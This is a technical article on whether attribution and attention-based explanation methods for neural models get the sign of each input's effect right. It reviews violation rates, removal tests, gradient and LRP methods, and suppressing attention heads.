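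The study tests which tokens an explanation selects, not the signs of their weights. It also removes 80% of each text, whereas the violation test removes one input, so the share of violation results that change with the replacement function may not be 18%. But in the violation test too, the disagreement can be large for a particular model and dataset, and the best function depends on the model. Hase and colleagues found mask tokens among the least disruptive choices for BERT. In a small trial of 100 texts on GPT-2, which is not trained on masked text, Basu and Chakraborty got win rates for attention of about 13% with masking and 60% with deletion.

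### What the proposed repairs fix

As a safeguard, Liu and colleagues average over three replacement functions, which limits the error from any one of them. But if the altered inputs from all three are unfamiliar to the model, the error remains. Agreement among the functions on an individual example would be stronger evidence than their average, which is why Basu and Chakraborty recommend checking for it.

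F-Fidelity runs the test on a fine-tuned copy of the model. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune the copy on inputs from which they have randomly removed elements, up to a fixed share of each input. In the test, they remove a random subset of the top-weighted elements, never more than that share of the input. For example, with a limit of 10% and a text of 100 tokens, a test that would otherwise remove 25 of the top 50 tokens removes only 10. Because the removals in training are random, the copy cannot learn the class from the pattern of an explanation.

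To check F-Fidelity, its developers added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. For one explanation method on a set of small images, plain removal ranked the noisier explanations as better, with a correlation of 0.81 where −1 would be perfect. Remove and retrain did even worse, at 0.99, while F-Fidelity reached −0.60. But for an LSTM on short film reviews, plain removal gave a perfect overall ranking. This suggests that unfamiliar inputs may be a smaller problem for the LSTM text models in Liu and colleagues' study than for the image models. However, F-Fidelity measures accuracy and uses only non-negative explanation weights, so it does not test signs.

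Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity measures how faithful an explanation would be if the model could handle altered inputs, rather than how faithful it is to the model in use. The objection is fair, and it matters for signs because a word that contributes to a prediction in the fine-tuned copy may suppress it in the original. Their own alternative leaves the model unchanged, but it too uses abnormal inputs, such as "gorgeous a seductive an".

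Another repair controls how much of the input is kept. Some metrics keep each token with a probability equal to its explanation weight, so a method with high weights overall keeps more tokens and can score better for that reason alone. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) correct for this by raising each method's weights to a power chosen to give every method the same average. For example, weights of 0.81 and 0.49 average 0.65, and their square roots, 0.9 and 0.7, average 0.8. They also run the test both with the model's original attention held fixed and with attention recomputed, which separates the effect of losing a token's content from the effect of the resulting shift in attention.

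This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it solves a problem that the violation test hardly has, because that test always removes one input. The altered inputs are still unlike those the model was trained on, since Huang and Chan replace removed tokens with zero vectors. They also measure change as a distance between probability distributions, which doesn't show whether removing a token raised or lowered the probability of a given class.

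The most thorough remedy for unfamiliar inputs is to train the model on the same alterations the test uses. Hase and colleagues did this in 2021 by pairing every text in a training batch with a copy that had most of its tokens removed at random. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, and accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacement functions almost disappeared. Comprehensiveness scores fell by as much as 24 points, which suggests that ordinary models had scored higher partly because they reacted to unfamiliar inputs.

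Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the idea to the pretraining of a language model, Steerling-8B. The model learns to reconstruct texts in which a varying share of tokens, from none to all, has become mask tokens, so a mask token comes to represent missing information. They call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the effects that the explanation weights predict match the measured effects of interventions within a set tolerance.
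- **Validity:** the interventions are of a kind that the model has met in training.

In these terms, the violation test checks a crude form of agreement, and the out-of-distribution objection is that the test lacks validity. The tolerance also handles small effects sensibly. With a tolerance of 0.10, an explanation that predicts an effect of 0.02 passes when the measured effect is −0.01, even though the sign is wrong, while one that predicts 0.40 when the measured effect is −0.20 fails by a wide margin.

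Masking in training is a convincing way to achieve validity, but the account of Steerling-8B comes from its own developer, and the method does not help with a model that someone else has already trained without masking. Validity also does not solve the problems of redundancy and interaction. A model that handles missing words perfectly would still predict "negative" without "filthy" if "disgusting" remained, and "bad" would still have opposite effects with and without "not". Detecting these cases requires removing inputs in combination as well as one at a time. Testing every pair of words in a 100-word review takes 4,950 more runs of the model.

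## Which explanation methods get the sign wrong, and how often?

On the simpler attention models in Liu and colleagues' study, the best explanation method had a violation rate of about 7%, compared with about 31% for raw attention. On transformers, six of the nine methods did only slightly better or slightly worse than random weights. These differences depend partly on whether a method can return negative numbers. A method that can't is unable to mark an input as suppressing the prediction, so it can pass the violation test only when its top-weighted input doesn't suppress the prediction.

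### What each method returns

In the table below, f is the model's output for the predicted class, αᵢ is the attention weight of input i, and v(xᵢ) is the transformed vector that the attention layer mixes in for that input. In the last four methods, which are for transformers, A is the grid of attention weights in one head, with a row for each token that attends. ∇A contains the derivatives of f with respect to those weights, and Rᴬ contains their LRP relevance scores. I is the identity matrix, ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry, "mean" averages over heads, and a raised plus sign sets negative entries to zero.

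| Method | Explanation weight | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | αᵢ | No |
| Attention × input norm | αᵢ · ‖v(xᵢ)‖ | No |
| Attention × gradient | αᵢ · ∂f/∂αᵢ | Yes |
| Input × gradient | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + γ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dγ, for a baseline input x′ | Yes |
| Attention rollout | Product over layers of I + mean(A) | No |
| Partial LRP | mean(Rᴬ) in the last layer | Depends on the LRP rule |
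| Transformer attention attribution | Product over layers of I + mean((∇A ⊙ Rᴬ)⁺) | No |
| Generic attention attribution | Start with R = I; in each self-attention layer, add mean((∇A ⊙ A)⁺) · R to R | No |

The transformer methods produce a grid of scores. To get one weight per input, users normally take the row for the classification token, an extra token from which the model computes its prediction.

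### Maps that ignore the class

Raw attention, attention × input norm and attention rollout use only quantities from the model's ordinary run on the input, so they give the same result whichever class one asks about. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point this out for rollout in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. With two classes, the confidences sum to one, so a word that raises "negative" by 0.07 lowers "positive" by 0.07. An explanation that is identical for both classes can therefore have the right sign for only one of them.

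Rollout follows attention through the layers. Suppose the classification token attends to token A with a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and A attends to token B with a weight of 0.8 in the first. This path adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to B's score. Rollout uses the identity matrix to represent the skip connection, which carries each token's own vector past the attention layer. Since all these numbers are zero or positive, paths can only add to a score. If B pushes towards the prediction along one path and against it along another, the two effects should cancel out, but rollout adds them. Chefer and colleagues raise this objection and observe that the method often highlights irrelevant tokens.

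### Where the gradient methods get their sign

The derivative in attention × gradient measures how fast the output changes as the attention on an input changes. If that rate stayed constant, cutting the attention weight from αᵢ to 0 would lower the output by αᵢ · ∂f/∂αᵢ. This product is the explanation weight, which therefore estimates ΔC under zeroed attention.

In the review where "service" has an attention weight of 0.42, removing the word raises the confidence in "negative" from 0.81 to 0.88. If the derivative is −0.15, attention × gradient gives 0.42 × (−0.15) = −0.063, close to the measured ΔC of −0.07. Raw attention gives 0.42, which has the wrong sign.

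Zeroed attention is also one of the three replacement functions in Liu and colleagues' test, so the test favors this method. Its good results are still meaningful, because a faithful explanation should predict the effect of removing an input. But the published rates are averages over the three functions, so they don't show how much of the method's lead would remain under deletion alone.

The sign can also depend on which output the method differentiates. Liu and colleagues differentiate ŷ without specifying whether it is the confidence or the class score before the softmax. In a model with only the classes "sport" and "politics", a word that raises the score for "sport" by 1 and the score for "politics" by 2 lowers the confidence in "sport", even though the derivative of the score for "sport" would be positive.

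Input × gradient uses each token's vector instead of its attention weight. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) defines a token's relevance as the dot product of its vector and the gradient. For a vector of (2, −1) and a gradient of (−0.10, 0.05), the relevance is −0.20 − 0.05 = −0.25. The paper also shows that attention heads do not preserve the total relevance, so some heads count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

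A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to an input. Suppose a model's output rises one-for-one with x from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3, the derivative is zero, so input × gradient returns 0 even though x caused the whole rise. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the slope over the path from 0 to 3, which gives 1/3, and multiplies it by 3 to get 1, the full rise. However, the path moves all the tokens from the baseline to their actual values together, whereas the violation test removes one token from the full text. When words interact, as "not" and "bad" do, the two procedures can give opposite signs.

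### Relevance propagation

LRP starts at the output for the predicted class and divides its relevance among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each supplied. If two units supply 3 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 1, their shares are 3/2 = 1.5 and −1/2 = −0.5. Chefer and colleagues' rule for ordinary layers leaves out the negative term, so the shares become 1 and 0. Whether partial LRP can return a negative weight thus depends on the version, and Liu and colleagues do not specify their rule. The method's inventors used it to compare attention heads and prune the less relevant ones. They did not propagate the relevance back to the input, so there was already reason to doubt that partial LRP could explain the effects of single tokens.

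### Two methods that discard suppression

Chefer and colleagues describe their own method, transformer attention attribution, as iteratively removing negative contributions. In each layer, it multiplies relevance by gradient, keeps only the positive results, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does.

Three months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) presented generic attention attribution in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. This method replaces the relevance scores with the attention weights, which makes it easier to implement, and adds rules for models such as LXMERT, in which text and image tokens attend to each other. It too removes negative values. The version in InterpretDL, a software library for explanations, sets them to zero before averaging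 over heads.

As published, both methods only add and multiply non-negative numbers, so their scores cannot be negative and they can identify contributors but not suppressors. A weight of zero may mean that a token has no effect or that it pushes against the prediction. For the Yelp review, an ideal map of this kind would highlight "horrible garbage" and leave both "good service" and the irrelevant words blank.

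Chefer and colleagues set negative values of attention × gradient to zero before averaging across heads, so a suppressing token can end up with a positive weight. Suppose that a token's value is 0.4 in one of two heads and −0.6 in the other. The average is −0.1, so the token suppresses on balance. Setting the negative value to zero first changes the average to (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

Transformer attention attribution can lose a sign even earlier, at the skip connections, where the network adds two branches. If the branches supply 1,000 and −999 and their sum has a relevance of 1, plain LRP gives them shares of 1,000 and −999. To keep such large shares from destabilizing the calculation, Chefer and colleagues rescale them so that neither branch's total is negative. In this example, both branches get about 0.5, so the branch that lowered the sum receives a positive share.

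Later methods also kept only the positive gradients. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) suggests they may have done so partly because the alternatives gave poor results. In its examples, heatmaps based on the absolute gradient did not distinguish between classes, and heatmaps based on the full signed gradient did not completely cover the relevant region. Covering the object is a reasonable aim for a visualisation, but it is different from getting the sign of each region's effect right.

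Liu and colleagues summarise the two methods as ∇α ⊙ Rᵅ and α ⊙ ∇α. These formulas omit the step that removes negative values, and the researchers don't say whether their implementation kept it. If it did, the method with the lowest violation rate on transformers cannot identify any suppressing inputs. Otherwise, they tested a signed variant of the published method, and users of the standard software may get different rates.

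### The violation rates

The averages for the simpler models come mostly from text tasks, while those for transformers come from only four combinations of model and dataset, all in visual question answering.

| Method | Violation rate, simpler models | Violation rate, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention × input norm | 0.244 | 0.423 |
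| Input × gradient | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Partial LRP | – | 0.461 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.434 |
| Transformer attention attribution | – | 0.265 |
| Generic attention attribution | – | 0.212 |

On the simpler models, every method had fewer violations than random weights. Raw attention had 27% fewer, and attention × gradient had 84% fewer. The three methods that can return negative weights ranked highest, which fits Liu and colleagues' conclusion that methods with only positive weights do worst.

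The transformer results fit that conclusion less well. Input × gradient can return negative weights, yet it had the highest violation rate of any method. Partial LRP, raw attention, rollout, attention × input norm and integrated gradients all came within five percentage points of random weights. The averages come from only four combinations and have no confidence intervals, so differences of one or two points are not a sound basis for ranking these methods. Attention × gradient and the two methods by Chefer and colleagues did clearly better, with 39%, 43% and 55% fewer violations than random weights, but even the best of them failed in more than one example in five.

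The study's text gives a 14% increase in the rate for attention × gradient from the simpler models to transformers, but the table shows a 22-point increase, from 0.069 to 0.287. The 14% figure may compare the best method in each group, since the difference between attention × gradient on the simpler models and generic attention attribution on transformers is 14 points.

### What random weights should score

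How far these rates are from chance depends on how Liu and colleagues drew the signs of the random weights, which they do not report. If each sign were equally likely to be positive or negative, half of the examples in which removal changes the confidence would be violations. A rate of 0.425 would then mean that removal left the confidence exactly unchanged in 15% of examples, and 0.468 would mean 6%. That could happen if a model is so certain that its confidence is rounded to one.

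More likely, the random weights were all positive. A violation then occurs whenever a randomly chosen input suppresses the prediction, so a rate of 0.425 means that 42.5% of such inputs do. A model predicts the class that its inputs support overall, so it makes sense that slightly more than half of them contribute to the prediction.

On this reading, the random row is the right comparison for raw attention, rollout and the other methods without negative weights, because it shows how often someone would be wrong if they picked an input at random and assumed that it contributes. A method that can return either sign would have an error rate of about 0.5 if its signs were uninformative. Input × gradient is at that level on transformers, with a rate of 0.501.

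Many of the method's violations may come from effects too small to have a stable sign. Its average comprehensiveness on transformers was 0.090, compared with 0.318 for generic attention attribution and 0.028 for random weights, so even the inputs it ranked highest had rather little effect. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the method misjudges influential inputs.

### Good sufficiency, poor sign

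Some methods have nearly the same sufficiency, the average loss of confidence when the model receives only the top-weighted inputs, but very different violation rates. Lower is better for both measures. On transformers, attention × input norm had a sufficiency of 0.146 and a violation rate of 0.423, while attention × gradient had 0.145 and 0.287. Integrated gradients had a slightly better sufficiency, 0.139, but a violation rate of 0.419. A developer who chose between attention × gradient and integrated gradients by sufficiency would pick integrated gradients, whose violation rate is 13 percentage points higher.

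The same pattern appears in individual models. On BUTD and LXMERT, raw attention and attention × input norm had violation rates of about 40%, yet Liu and colleagues found that they scored about as well as attention × gradient, or better, on sufficiency and area under the threshold-performance curve.

For the simpler models, sufficiency partly reflects the signs. Integrated gradients scored −0.004 on them, meaning the models were on average slightly more confident with only the top-weighted inputs than with the complete input. The metric keeps inputs in order of decreasing weight, so the inputs that a signed method marks as suppressing come last. Leaving those out can raise the confidence. An explanation without negative weights cannot rank suppressing inputs below irrelevant ones.

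The averages are also a poor guide to any particular model, because violation rates differ widely between settings. Integrated gradients had a violation rate of 4% on BUTD but 23% on the CNN model with additive attention, although both belong to the group in which it averaged 9.5%. BUTD answers questions about images and the CNN model classifies text, so the difference may come from the task as well as the architecture. Liu and colleagues report that attention × gradient passed the test in some special cases, but no method passed in every case.

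### Evidence since 2022

Other researchers do not seem to have repeated the violation test on any model, including current language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, still cites the 2022 result for the claim that most methods produce faithfulness violations. The rates in the table come from one group's experiments with models that were already a few years old at the time.

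Newer comparisons score methods on how well they order the important inputs and, like the older metrics, can miss sign errors. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes sentences in order of importance and measures how quickly the probability of the generated answer falls. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3, combining explanations of successive reasoning steps into a graph beat the simpler approach in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses similar deletion and insertion curves for models that reason about images. For correctly answered questions in one benchmark, rollout had a deletion score of 0.429, compared with 0.380 for a newer form of LRP and 0.344 for the best method (lower is better).

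Basu and Chakraborty's comparison with random token sets is the closest recent equivalent to the random row, although it doesn't test signs either. It confirms that a method's performance in one setting is a poor guide to its performance in another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens that gradients selected beat 97.2% of random sets on natural language inference, but only 42.2% on news topics.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measures how often a prediction flips after an editor model rewrites the tokens that an explanation marks as important. In one set of results for short film reviews, rewriting the tokens chosen by gradient length, which has no sign, flipped 67.5% of predictions, compared with 32.0% for tokens chosen by input × gradient. On news topics, the two methods were almost equal, at 22.0% and 21.5%. A method that can return negative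 weights is therefore not necessarily better at finding the inputs that support a prediction.

The same paper reports figures relevant to running the violation test on a current chat model. It measured the share of altered news texts that were so improbable that they fell outside the range of 99% of the original texts. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, the share was at most 5.1% with any of the violation test's three functions (deletion, mask tokens and zeroed attention). For the instruction-tuned version, it was 12 to 60% with deletion, 51 to 79% with zeroed attention and 86 to 98% with mask tokens, depending on the explanation method that selected the tokens. With the editor models, it was 4.5 to 6.4%.

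Removing a single token would probably disturb the model less, but copying the 2022 procedure directly could still count the model's reactions to strange inputs as sign errors. Rewriting the token with an editor model avoids most of that problem, but it measures a different effect from deletion, because replacing "horrible" with "great" compares the word with its opposite instead of with its absence.

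## Why do weights that are never negative mislead?

In a deep network, it is hard to separate how much attention an input receives from the direction in which it pushes the prediction. In a model with one attention layer and a linear readout, an input's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by a term that sets the direction. A heatmap of the attention weights leaves out that second term. The same formula shows why two reasonable ways of removing an input can give its effect opposite signs.

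### A model with one attention layer

Suppose a classifier with two classes has no encoder, so its attention layer mixes the tokens' own value vectors vᵢ. A linear readout then takes the dot product of the mixture with a fixed vector r, which gives a score z for the predicted class. Since both steps are linear, applying the readout to each value first gives the same result:

z = r · Σ αᵢvᵢ = Σ αᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ = r · vᵢ

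Here sᵢ is the projected value of input i, not the score that enters the softmax. It equals the z the model would produce if input i had all the attention. The confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so anything that raises z also raises the confidence.

Because αᵢ is never negative, the sign of an input's contribution comes entirely from sᵢ. Suppose this model classifies the mixed Yelp review as negative. The phrase "horrible garbage" has an attention weight of 0.6 and a projected value of 3, while "good service" has a weight of 0.4 and a projected value of −2. The score is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. A heatmap shows the weights but not the projected values, which determine the signs.

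An input with no attention adds nothing to z, so in this model "good service" can lower the score only if it receives attention. The more weight a model gives to opposing evidence like this, the more strongly the heatmap highlights it.

The gradient supplies the missing factor, sᵢ, which is the rate at which z changes when αᵢ changes and the other weights stay fixed. Attention × gradient therefore gives αᵢsᵢ, which is 1.8 and −0.8 for the review. The method is exact in this model because z is a linear function of the weights, and the explanation weights add up to z. Further layers break this equality.

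### Removing an input can change the other weights

When someone sets an attention weight to zero and leaves the others alone, z falls by αᵢsᵢ. Deleting the token has a different effect. The softmax then runs over the remaining tokens, whose weights grow in proportion until they sum to one again. The new score is (z − αᵢsᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ), so the fall is:

z − (z − αᵢsᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ) = αᵢ(sᵢ − z)/(1 − αᵢ)

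The sign now depends on whether sᵢ exceeds z, the attention-weighted average of all the projected values. An input that supports the prediction still gets a negative sign if its sᵢ is below that average.

In a made-up example, three inputs have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and projected values of 1, 4 and −1, so z = 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.5.

| Input | Attention αᵢ | Projected value sᵢ | Attention × gradient αᵢsᵢ | Fall in z without rescaling | Fall in z with rescaling |
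|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.63 |

Raw attention gives its largest weight to input 1. Removing that input without rescaling the other weights lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.0 and the confidence from 0.82 to 0.73, so the explanation passes the violation test. If the other two weights are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4, the score rises to 2.0 and the confidence to 0.88, so it fails. Attention × gradient gives its largest weight to input 2, and removing that input lowers the score with or without rescaling.

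Attention × gradient does not always succeed. If two inputs have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and projected values of 1 and 3, their contributions are 0.8 and 0.6, so the method ranks the first input higher. But z is 1.4, and deleting the first input raises it to 3 because the second input's weight becomes 1. The method predicts the effect of setting a weight to zero while the other stays fixed, and deleting the input can have the opposite effect.

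Raw attention can get the sign wrong for more inputs when deleting an input also rescales the remaining weights. The predicted class has a positive score in this model, so every input with a negative projected value is below average, and so are many inputs with a positive value. For raw attention, the violation rate with rescaling must therefore be at least as high as the rate without it. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether their zeroed-attention function rescales the remaining weights.

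Replacing an input with a mask token can make that input appear to either raise or lower the score. Suppose a mask token with a projected value of 0 replaces input 1 and receives a share β of the attention. The other inputs keep their proportions, so the score becomes (1 − β) × 2.0. If β is 0.5, the score falls to 1.0, as it does when the weight is zeroed without rescaling. If β is 0.1, the score rises to 1.8. The sign of the apparent effect changes at β = 0.25, and β has nothing to do with the word being tested.

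### Compared with zero or with the average?

The two kinds of removal compare an input with different reference points. Zero is a questionable one because the sign of an input's effect measured against it can change even when the model's predictions don't. In the three-input example, adding 2 to every projected value and subtracting 2 from the final score leaves the prediction unchanged on every possible text, because attention weights always sum to one. But attention × gradient changes from 0.5, 1.2 and −0.2 to 1.5, 1.8 and 0.2, which turns the third input from a suppressor into a contributor.

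The falls with rescaling stay at −0.5, 1.07 and −0.63. The falls without rescaling change, because removal then leaves weights that no longer sum to one, which never happens in normal use. The readout therefore receives an unfamiliar input, which is the same problem as before but inside the network.

The gradient with respect to eᵢ, the score that enters the softmax for input i, uses the other reference point. Raising eᵢ gives input i more attention and all the others less, and z changes at a rate of αᵢ(sᵢ − z). In the one-layer model, this rate always has the same sign as the effect of deletion. For the three inputs, it is −0.25, 0.75 and −0.5. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives both gradients for a single attention head, but it differentiates the training loss instead of a class score and uses the result to study learning. Whether the gradient with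 respect to eᵢ would lower violation rates in trained models is an open question.

Comparing each input with the average also has a drawback. If every input has a projected value of 2, deleting any one of them changes nothing, and αᵢ(sᵢ − z) is zero for every input. An explanation based on this score would highlight nothing, even though every word supports the prediction. Attention × gradient would give every word a positive weight, which is probably what most readers want to see.

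### What other explanation methods recover

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* analyses a slightly larger model, with several attention heads in one layer and a linear readout that averages over them. The paper derives the gradient of this model's output with respect to a token's input vector. The gradient has two parts, both proportional to the token's attention weight. The first describes how the token's value changes the output while attention stays fixed. The second describes how changing the token shifts attention toward or away from it, and contains the difference between the token's value and the attention-weighted average. The gradient therefore includes both reference points.

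The same paper examines LIME, which replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. For a model with one attention head and a long document, a word's LIME weight is approximately 1.5(αᵢsᵢ − αᵤsᵤ), where u is the placeholder in the same position. If a word contributes 0.02 and the placeholder would contribute 0.03, the word's LIME weight is about −0.015 even though its own contribution is positive. LIME therefore compares each word with how the model treats an unknown word, so the paper advises choosing the placeholder carefully.

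Neither method's sign is inherently the correct one, but both methods take the readout into account. A token whose projected value is zero has no direct effect on the score, but a heatmap will still highlight it if it gets a lot of attention. In the paper's example from a sentiment model, all the methods marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and input × gradient gave it a negative weight. The two attention maps, one averaged over heads and one taking the maximum, ranked "popular" highest.

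Averaging attention over heads loses more information about the sign. Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.4 in each of two heads, with projected values of 2 in one and −3 in the other. Its contribution to the score is (0.8 − 1.2)/2 = −0.2, but its average attention is 0.4, the same as if both values were positive.

### Is it the sign or the size that helps?

Attention × gradient differs from raw attention in two respects. It can mark suppression, and it gives less weight to inputs that receive attention but have little effect. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues tested one version that kept only the sign of the gradient and another that kept only its size. The violation rates were:

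| Explanation weight | Yelp | AGNews | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an explanation method needs to identify the direction of an effect. They point out that adding the sign alone improves considerably on raw attention, and that dropping the sign from the full gradient makes violations more common. Both observations are correct, but the version that uses only the size of the gradient has no negative weights, and on all three datasets it did at least as well as the version that uses only the sign. The difference was 11 points on AGNews and 1 or 2 points on Yelp and VQA 2.0, where it is too small to mean much without confidence intervals.

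Which input the violation test examines helps explain the rates. When each input has one attention weight, multiplying that weight by a sign doesn't change its absolute value, so the test examines the most attended input for both raw attention and the sign version. For the size version and the full method, it examines the input with the largest product of attention and gradient size. In the three-input example, the test examines input 1 for the first pair of methods and input 2 for the second.

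On Yelp, 31% of the most attended inputs suppressed the prediction, compared with 15% of the inputs with the largest product. Choosing a different input therefore halved the violation rate without any information about direction. Adding the sign lowered the rate by 15 points for the most attended input and by 13 points for the input with the largest product, so the choice of input and the sign mattered about equally on Yelp. On AGNews, the choice of input mattered more. If we count it first, it accounted for 21 of the 25 points between raw attention and the full method. On VQA 2.0, it accounted for 15 of 34 points, and the sign accounted for the other 19.

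The gradient's sign was also much less reliable on the most attended input. On Yelp it was wrong in 16% of cases for that input, but in only 2% for the input with the largest product. Two mechanisms already described could produce this gap. Some of the most attended inputs may have almost no effect, which makes the sign of ΔC close to random. Others may be like input 1, with a positive projected value that is below average, so the gradient's sign is right under one kind of removal and wrong under another. Telling these apart would require violation rates broken down by replacement function and by effect size.

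The ablation also helps explain why attention × input norm, which cannot return negative weights either, improved only modestly on raw attention. This method multiplies attention by the length of the value vector, but the readout uses only the part of that vector that lies along r. If r is (4, −3), the value vector (3, 4) has length 5 but a projected value of 12 − 12 = 0. The norm makes this input look important, while the gradient correctly gives it a weight of zero.

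### Why training doesn't remove suppressing inputs

Training does, to some extent, move attention away from inputs that lower the model's confidence in the right answer when attended to. Agarwal and colleagues show that gradient descent increases attention to inputs whose values reduce the training loss by more than the attention-weighted average, and decreases it for the others. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, proves that this gradient is identical to a reinforcement learning update rule that favours actions with better results than average. This tendency fits the finding that raw attention had fewer violations than random weights, at least on the simpler models.

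But training adjusts parameters that all texts share, using the correct labels. When the model classifies a new review, it has no label to show which words support the correct class. It computes attention from the query and the keys, and the key for "good" is much the same in a positive review as in a negative one. If attending to "good" reduces the loss over the whole training set, the model will probably attend to it in mixed reviews too, and the word's value will push the score towards "positive". High attention then marks words that tend to be informative about the class, whichever class they support, as Serrano and Smith suspected in 2019.

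### Attention heads that suppress

In a language model, every possible next token is a class with its own score, and some attention heads mainly suppress these scores. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one such head, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", because words that have occurred once often occur again. L10H7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war".

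McDougall and colleagues first established this from the head's parameters. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attended only to that token, the token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. The same was true in 78.24% of cases where the head attended strongly to a token in ordinary web text. A version of the head that could only do copy suppression kept 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's output.

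This suppression helps the model. Removing the head increases the loss, and removing only its direct effect on the output changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues offer several theories of why such heads form, including that they correct naive copying by earlier layers, but call these theories speculative. They also found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in the Pythia models.

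Whether a highlight on "love" misleads depends on which word the model predicts. If it predicts "war", the head's attention to "love" helped by lowering the score of a competing word, so a reader who takes the highlight as support for "war" is right about this head. That reading is wrong when the model predicts the word that the head suppresses. For example, in one sentence John and Mary go to a store, Mary hands a bottle of milk to someone, and the model correctly predicts "John" as the recipient. Some heads copy "John" to the output, while L10H7 and another head attend to the same name and lower its score, though not enough to change the answer. A map that averages attention over heads adds the two groups together, even though they have opposite effects on the score.

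Even so, deleting "John" from the sentence would almost certainly lower the probability of "John" as the answer, because the copying heads would have nothing to copy. A token can feed a suppressing head and still support the answer overall. A polarity violation requires the token's combined opposing paths to outweigh its supporting ones.

The amount of attention can also stay constant while its effect on the output changes. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, attention to the forbidden word was about the same whether the model obeyed or not. But for prompts that strongly invited that word, the last layer's attention output lowered the word's score by 1.2 when the model obeyed and by 0.8 when it failed. These figures cover everything the layer attended to, so they don't isolate the effect of attention to the forbidden word.

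### Writers and cancellers

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that, within the same task, some heads support the correct answer ("writers") and others suppress it ("cancellers"). The study used three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as A if the digits add up to more than 7, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. Wang selected heads that responded to the labels and measured each one's effect on the answer. Across six combinations of model and task, there were 54 cases of writers and 27 of cancellers.

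On 500 new prompts per combination, switching off the cancellers by setting their outputs to zero raised accuracy in every combination, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The models were only 55 to 61% accurate to begin with, on a task with two possible answers, so the cancellers opposed a correct answer that the models often missed anyway. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead, the benefit was less consistent, and accuracy changed by −0.2 to +7.4 points.

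One experiment almost completely separates the two factors of αᵢsᵢ. A canceller in the smallest model, L11.H4, drew nearly all of its negative effect from the labels in the examples. Wang shuffled the value vectors among the positions but kept the head's attention weights fixed, so a heatmap of those weights would not have changed. The shuffle removed 82% of the negative effect on one task and 52% on the other.

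The study also shows that the size of an effect doesn't indicate its sign. When Wang ranked heads by the absolute size of their effect, the top 20 for each model on one family of rules included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the other family, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. Choosing influential inputs helped in Liu and colleagues' ablation because most of those inputs happened to support the prediction, but the most influential heads in Wang's study were sometimes mainly suppressors.

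The sign of a head's effect has to be computed for each prediction, because a head that suppresses the correct answer in one task can support it in another. Identifying the suppressing heads once and reversing the sign of their attention in every later heatmap would therefore fail. When the same model had to supply antonyms, switching off L11.H4 lowered the score of the correct answer slightly, by 0.07, so the head was supporting that answer. On questions about capital cities, it had almost no effect.

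## Which features of the model make sign errors more common?

Depth is the only model feature that an experiment has tied directly to the violation rate. When Liu and colleagues added non-linear layers to their text models, almost every explanation method made more sign errors. Other features also make explanations less faithful, including the way deep models mix and normalise their inputs, the similarity of an encoder's outputs, and tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little content. There are good reasons to expect these features to cause sign errors too, but the researchers who studied them did not measure the violation rate.

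### Adding layers

Liu and colleagues suspected that depth raises the violation rate, because explanation methods that worked well on the simpler models often did worse on transformers, which have many more layers. They tested this with the four text models on the Yelp and SST reviews. On both datasets, the violation rate averaged over the four models rose with the number of layers for almost all explanation methods.

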